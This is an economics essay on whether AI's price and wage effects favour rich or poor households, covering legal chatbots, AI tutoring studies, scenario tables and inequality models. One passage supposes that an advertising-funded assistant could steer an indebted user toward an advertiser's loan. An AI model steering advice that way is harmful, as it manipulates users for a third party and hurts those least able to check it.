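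A chatbot can explain a tenant's rights and draft a letter, but it can't represent the tenant in court. A randomised study in a Massachusetts court, which James Greiner and colleagues published in 2013, suggests how much representation matters. All the tenants had received lessons on eviction procedure and help with their forms. About two-thirds of those also offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A free chatbot gives roughly the same help with forms. That help may be much better than nothing, but the study doesn't measure its effect because every tenant received it.

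Mistakes also reduce the $35 gain in the lease example. If a chatbot's advice is worth $40 when it is right, but one time in fifty it is so wrong that the tenant loses $1,000, the expected loss is $20 and the tenant gains about $15 on average. A family with a lawyer may use the same chatbot only to save time on a first draft, which the lawyer then corrects.

AI makes it cheaper to sue as well as to defend against a lawsuit. If a debt collector's cost of filing a claim fell from $100 to $20, smaller debts would become worth taking to court, and many of the people who owe them are poor. Free legal advice from AI might then only offset the harm from the extra claims.

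Tutoring is more clearly a luxury. Edward Kim, Joshua Goodman and Martin West found that the number of private tutoring centres in the United States roughly tripled between 1997 and 2016, mostly in areas with high incomes and well-educated parents. A free AI tutor could therefore narrow a gap caused by income, provided that pupils learn from it. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, six weeks of teacher-guided after-school lessons with a chatbot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short programme.

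Using an AI tutor without guidance can be worse than having no tutor. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in an exam where chatbots were not available. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm to exam results. ChatGPT has had a free study mode that works in a similar way since 2025, but pupils have to choose it over asking for the answer, and parents with time to supervise homework can make sure they do.

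### Free and paid versions

Rich and poor users of a free service get the same product only if they all use the free version. AI companies usually reserve their strongest models, or heavy use of them, for subscribers. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.6% of average household spending in the bottom quintile and 0.15% in the top quintile.

For ordinary use, the paid version doesn't seem to matter much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among users with otherwise similar habits, paid subscribers had a median value only $2.90 a month higher, after subtracting the subscription price. The difference may be larger for a long contract or a complicated diagnosis, where a weaker model is more likely to miss something. Richer households would also have paid a professional in those cases.

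Advertising could keep good models free. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 70% of participants preferred a version with advertising to a free version or a subscription, with little difference between lower-income (69%) and higher-income (72%) participants. But an assistant that earns money from advertisers may steer its users. If a user asks how to deal with a debt and the assistant favours an advertiser's loan, the advice can cost more than a subscription, and people who can't afford a second opinion are the least likely to find out.

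## The size of the price effect, and how it compares with changes in income

A price fall in one market rarely changes a household's living standards much, because most categories take a small part of its budget. Several price falls together can have a larger effect. The four scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each uses price changes of 10%, so readers who expect 5% or 20% can scale the results.

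- Services: finance, insurance, software, legal services and education become 10% cheaper.
- Services and health care: health care also becomes 10% cheaper for the households that pay for it.
- Services, health care and goods: food, vehicles and other goods become 10% cheaper too.
- Services with dearer electricity: the services become 10% cheaper, but electricity becomes 10% more expensive.

### The arithmetic

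The table lists the budget shares behind the scenarios. The shares for health care, food and education come from the Consumer Expenditure Surveys. The finance row uses Gindelsky and Martin's shares from the national accounts, because the surveys miss fund fees and banks' unpriced services. The professional services row uses Arvai and Mann's shares for the poorest and richest tenths of working households. In every column, vehicles are 37% of transport spending, and furniture and household supplies are 4.5% of the budget.

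| Share of spending, without pension contributions (%) | Lowest quintile | Highest quintile | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 4.5 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Education | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Legal and other professional services | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Software | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Health care | 9.8 | 8.1 | 13.0 |
| Food, including restaurants | 15.9 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Vehicles | 5.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
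| Clothing, furniture and household supplies | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Electricity | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The column for households over 65 is the roughest, because only its health care and education figures are specific to older households. The rest are averages for all households or midpoints between the two quintiles.

In the services scenario, the four service categories make up 4.5 + 2.4 + 0.3 + 0.0 = 7.2% of the lowest quintile's spending, so a 10% price fall saves these households 0.72% of their spending. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they spent an average of $37,935 in 2025, or about $37,200 without pension contributions, so they would save about $268 a year. Their average pre-tax income was $18,125, so the saving is 1.5% of income. The same calculation for the highest quintile gives a saving of 1.58% of spending, which is about $2,070 a year or 0.7% of income.

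| Scenario | Lowest quintile, % of spending | Highest quintile, % of spending | Over 65, % of spending | Lowest quintile, % of income | Highest quintile, % of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Services and health care | 1.70 | 2.39 | 2.15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Services, health care and goods | 4.63 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Services with dearer electricity | 0.36 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

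The table gives no gain relative to income for households over 65, because many retirees live partly on savings that don't count as income.

The highest quintile gains more relative to its spending in every scenario, by 0.65 to 1.04 percentage points. Lower prices barely affect this gap, because they are worth about 2.9% of spending to both quintiles. Cheaper groceries favour the poor, but cheaper restaurant meals and vehicles favour the rich.

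A 10% rise in electricity prices would cancel half of the lowest quintile's gain from cheaper services, but only about a ninth of the highest quintile's. A 20% rise would cancel all of the lowest quintile's gain.

### What would change the answer

Most of the top quintile's lead in the services scenario comes from finance. If finance and insurance did not get cheaper, the lead would shrink from 0.86 points to 0.21. If health care and goods got cheaper as well, both quintiles would gain 4.18% of spending, and any extra fall in grocery prices would make the poor gain more. The finance shares are also among the least certain, because there is disagreement over who receives banks' unpriced services. With Arvai and Mann's shares for finance (5.5% at the bottom and 7.0% at the top), the lead in the services scenario is 0.36 points.

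Starting from the services scenario, grocery prices would have to fall by about 25% to close the gap between the quintiles. Health care prices would have to fall by about 50%.

As a share of income rather than spending, the lowest quintile gains more than the top in all four scenarios, but this result depends on its reported income, which is only about half of what it spends. If the lowest quintile's true resources equal its spending, cheaper services are worth 0.7% of its resources, the same as their share of income for the top quintile. If electricity also becomes more expensive, the top quintile gains more.

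Counting medical bills that others pay can also reverse the result. If services and all health care become 10% cheaper, the single adult on Medicaid in the earlier health care example gains 3.7% of total consumption and the high-income family gains 3.3%. But almost all of the single adult's gain goes to taxpayers.

### Price shocks that spread between industries

The scenarios leave out the effect of one industry's prices on another's. Lara Jáuregui, Weber and colleagues, in *Price Shocks are Redistribution Shocks*, include it for price rises in 71 American industries. They assume that an industry's prices cover its purchases from other industries, its imports, its wages and its profits. If farm products make up 30% of a food manufacturer's costs and farm prices rise by 10%, the manufacturer's prices rise by about 3%. Its customers then face higher costs too, and so on down the chain.

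In matrix form, the calculation is:

change in other prices = (I − A′)⁻¹ × B′ × initial price change

A and B come from the national input-output tables. A records what the other industries buy from one another for each dollar of output, and B records what they buy from the industry where the price change began. The inverse adds up all the later rounds of price changes. Lara Jáuregui and colleagues then weight the price changes by each income decile's budget shares to get an inflation rate for each decile.

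These estimates use the actual price changes between the second quarters of 2021 and 2022, one industry at a time. The change in food manufacturers' prices raised living costs by 1.06% for the poorest tenth of households and 0.47% for the richest tenth, so the effect was about 127% larger for the poorest. For petrol and other petroleum products, the figures were 1.76% and 1.14%, so the effect was about 55% larger for the poorest. In percentage points, the two gaps are almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.62.

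The calculation is close to linear, so price falls of the same size would help the poorest tenth most. This supports the idea that cheaper groceries would be the most valuable saving from AI for poor households. Cheaper farming could favour either rich or poor households, depending on which businesses buy the farms' output. Food manufacturers account for 6.3% of spending in the poorer half of households and 3.2% in the richest tenth, while restaurants and bars account for 4.6% and 7.3%. If farms sold only to restaurants, cheaper farming would favour the rich, but in practice the products that use farm output matter more to the poor.

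Lara Jáuregui and colleagues also estimated the effect on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. They divided each household's income by one plus the inflation rate for its tenth, then recalculated the coefficient. Price rises in eight industries, including food, fuel and health care, together raised the coefficient by 0.0023, roughly its average annual rise between 1980 and 2021, according to the Luxembourg Income Study. This method probably understates the effect, because it assumes that every household spends exactly its income, while poorer households spend a larger proportion of theirs. It also assumes that firms pass on cost increases in full, and they might not do the same with savings.

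The shock of 2022 was unusually large, and much larger than the price changes AI has caused so far, but it changed the Gini coefficient by only 0.23 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The estimates below of AI's effect on wages use the same scale.

### Lower wage inequality and higher wealth inequality

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a survey of 28,588 British workers to measure exposure to AI. It counts workers as exposed if AI could do a large share of the tasks in their occupation. More than 60% of workers in the top tenth by income were exposed, compared with fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. The pattern was the opposite for earlier automation, such as industrial robots and office computers.

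They then built a model in which a new technology increases the share of tasks that machines can do in each occupation. Wages in an occupation follow this rule:

wage = (1 − machines' share of tasks) × (the occupation's weight in production ÷ its number of workers) × total output

Suppose AI raises machines' share of an occupation's tasks from 40% to 50%, while total output grows by 10.6%. Workers' share of the tasks falls by a sixth, from 60% to 50%, so wages in that occupation fall by about 8% despite the growth in output. In an occupation that AI does not affect, wages rise by 10.6%. Since AI affects high-paid occupations most, the wage gap narrows.

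Income from capital, by contrast, rises. Firms need more machines and software, but households do not save enough to fund all of them, so the return on capital goes up. Richer households own most of the capital and hold more of it in shares. For the highest earners, the extra income from capital exceeds the fall in wages.

| Change in the model | Automation, 1980–2014 | AI, 2014–2048 | AI that also makes exposed workers more productive | AI when firms choose how much to adopt |
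|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for wages (0–100) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Gini coefficient for wealth (0–100) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

The effects are largest in the last column because firms save more by replacing high-paid workers than low-paid ones, so they adopt more AI than they adopted earlier machines. Output then grows by a fifth, but almost none of the growth reaches the average worker.

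The wealth effect has the same direction in every version of the model, while the narrowing of wage gaps almost disappears when AI makes exposed workers more productive. The size of both effects depends on how much AI raises capital's share of income. In the main version, Rockall and colleagues suppose a rise of 5.5 percentage points because that is how much automation raised it. Workers in the model also can't change occupation or lose their jobs. If many did lose their jobs, the Gini coefficient for wages would miss the worst of the harm, since it covers only people who are still earning.

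The predicted fall of 1.73 points in wage inequality is about seven times as large as the effect of the 2022 price shock on income inequality. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers British wages over three decades and the second covers American household incomes in one year.

### Who works alongside AI and who competes with it

In other models, AI widens the wage gap. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, classify workers by their relationship to AI rather than by their pay. Some do work that AI can do, such as customer service, routine coding and translation. Others, such as software architects, build AI and are also useful elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

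A firm will not pay a translator more than it would pay for AI that does the same work, so the translator's wage follows the price of AI. If AI companies compete, that price equals the cost of producing AI, which in this model consists only of wages. The two conditions together give:

AI builders' wage ÷ replaceable workers' wage = (constant × AI's productivity)^(1 ÷ builders' weight in producing AI)

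The formula does not include the number of workers in each group, so training more people to build AI would not narrow the gap while AI is spreading through the economy. If builders' weight is one half, a 10% rise in AI's productivity widens the wage ratio by 21%.

Jackson and Kanik's equations can be solved with made-up but plausible numbers. Suppose replaceable workers account for 30% of the value of final production, AI builders for 20% and everyone else for 50%, and that builders and replaceable workers have equal weight in producing AI. Starting from the point at which AI is just good enough to be worth using, wages change like this:

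| Rise in AI's productivity | Replaceable workers | AI builders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.5% | +12% | +0.2% |
| 50% | −31% | +56% | +4% |

Total output grows as fast as the wages in the last column. The replaceable workers therefore lose a great deal while the economy as a whole gains almost nothing, and the growth that could compensate them comes later. All these wages are measured by what they can buy, so they already include the benefit of lower prices. But the model has only one consumer good, so it leaves out differences between what rich and poor households buy.

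If a single company controlled AI, it would charge more and sell less. Replaceable workers would lose less and builders would gain less, but total output would be lower and the company would take part of that output as profit.

This model doesn't show whether the poor lose relative to the rich, because the replaceable group includes both call-centre staff and well-paid programmers. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) addresses the question more directly by estimating how workers' skills affect their pay and choice of job, using a survey that has followed Americans since 1979. The paper then uses language models to rate how far AI could automate, speed up or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

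AI affects inequality most by making tasks simpler. If it helps someone with weak writing skills to produce an acceptable report, that person can compete for office jobs previously out of reach, and pay in those jobs falls relative to other work. In the moderate scenario, the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24% (from 6 to about 4.6, for example), and average wages rise by 28%.

These figures assume that every worker uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt then added the cost of learning to use it, which is highest for less skilled workers. With that cost included, the wage ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. This version seems the better guide to the next few years, since poorer Americans do use AI less. In it, low earners gain mainly relative to high earners.

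Income from capital depends on who owns the companies that profit. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that differ in skill and wealth and can't insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. In the model, household consumption ends up lower than it would be without automation when few households own the profits from automation and displaced workers struggle to retrain. It ends up higher with wider ownership, larger productivity gains and less disruption. Bayraktar places the current American economy near the boundary between the two outcomes. The pessimistic case deliberately combines several unfavourable assumptions, so it is more useful as a stress test than as a prediction.

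### What incomes have done so far

Recent income data are mixed, and none of them isolate the effect of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that pre-tax income rose by 6.8% in the lowest quintile in 2024 and did not change in the highest, while prices rose by 2.9%. A 9.0% increase in wages and salaries was one of the main reasons for the gain in the lowest quintile.

The surveys show income in the lowest quintile rising by roughly 8% to 9% in 2025, faster than the average of 6.4%. But Equitable Growth (2026), a think tank that studies inequality, reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis's broader measure of personal income rose by only 1.5% after inflation in the lowest quintile, against 2.1% for all households. The broader measure is probably more reliable for 2025, because it includes benefits such as Medicaid and that year's survey had gaps in its data.

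Studies of AI's own effect on pay have found little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in AI-exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. By the end of 2024, chatbots had saved users around 3% of their working time but had not measurably changed their earnings or hours.

AI may affect hiring before it affects wages. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, an American payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers, while pay had hardly changed. Both studies cover AI systems much weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of how wages will change next.

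### How large an inflation gap would have to be

Following the first-order rule, the two channels can be added together:

rich household's lead = (its income growth − poor household's income growth) + (poor household's inflation − its own inflation)

An inflation gap can cancel a gap in income growth of the same size. If incomes grow one percentage point faster for poor households than for rich households, but the prices poor households pay also rise one point faster, real incomes grow at the same rate for both groups.

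Suppose AI raises all income from capital by 10% and leaves wages unchanged. If capital provides 15% of income in a rich household and 2% in a poor one, their incomes rise by 1.5% and 0.2%. To offset this gap, prices would have to fall by 1.3 percentage points more for the poor household than for the rich one.

Given the budget shares of the lowest and highest quintiles, cheaper groceries could offset the rich household's lead on their own only if grocery prices fell by 38%. If services also became 10% cheaper, that lead would grow to about 2.2 points, and grocery prices would have to fall by about 64%. Even robots that halved labour costs throughout the food industry would cut food prices by only about 25%.

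The same calculation can be applied to Althoff and Reichardt's wage projections. If the ratio of high to low wages falls by 24%, low earners gain about 32% relative to high earners. Prices would have to rise 32% more for low earners to cancel this, which would take nearly 70 years at the historical inflation gap of about 0.4 points a year. With the smaller fall of 15%, it would take about 40 years. The 0.86-point gap in the services scenario looks small compared with either wage change.

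Prices can determine whether rich or poor households gain more when their incomes grow at about the same pace. In Arvai and Mann's J-shaped result, incomes rose almost equally at the top and bottom, and prices accounted for most of the widening gap between them. Small price effects also matter more if AI is slow to affect wages, as the Danish evidence suggests it might be.

Many poor households have no wages. In the lowest quintile, a large share of income comes from Social Security, so wage projections apply to only part of the group. For a retired household that spends $51,800 a year, 10% cheaper services would be worth about $440 a year. If it also had $200,000 in a retirement account, a return half a percentage point higher would be worth $1,000 a year. A retired household without savings would gain only from the lower prices, and that gain would shrink if the lower prices also reduced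 the yearly increase in its benefits.

### When sellers keep part of the saving

The price and income channels are linked, because any saving that sellers do not pass on becomes someone's income. In the services scenario, the average household saves about $710 a year if sellers pass on everything. If they pass on only half, the lowest quintile saves $134 instead of $268, and the top quintile about $1,030 instead of $2,070. The gap in gains relative to spending also halves, from 0.86 points to 0.43, which makes the price channel look fairer.

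But sellers now keep about $355 per household as profit. If shareholders receive it all, and the richest tenth of households own 90% of shares, each household in that tenth receives about $3,200 before tax, roughly three times what the average top-quintile household loses in price savings. Households in the poorer half receive about $7 each. The $3,200 estimate is too high, because foreigners own some of the shares and most universities have no shareholders. Even at half that amount, the richest households would be better off when sellers keep the saving, and the poorest would be worse off.
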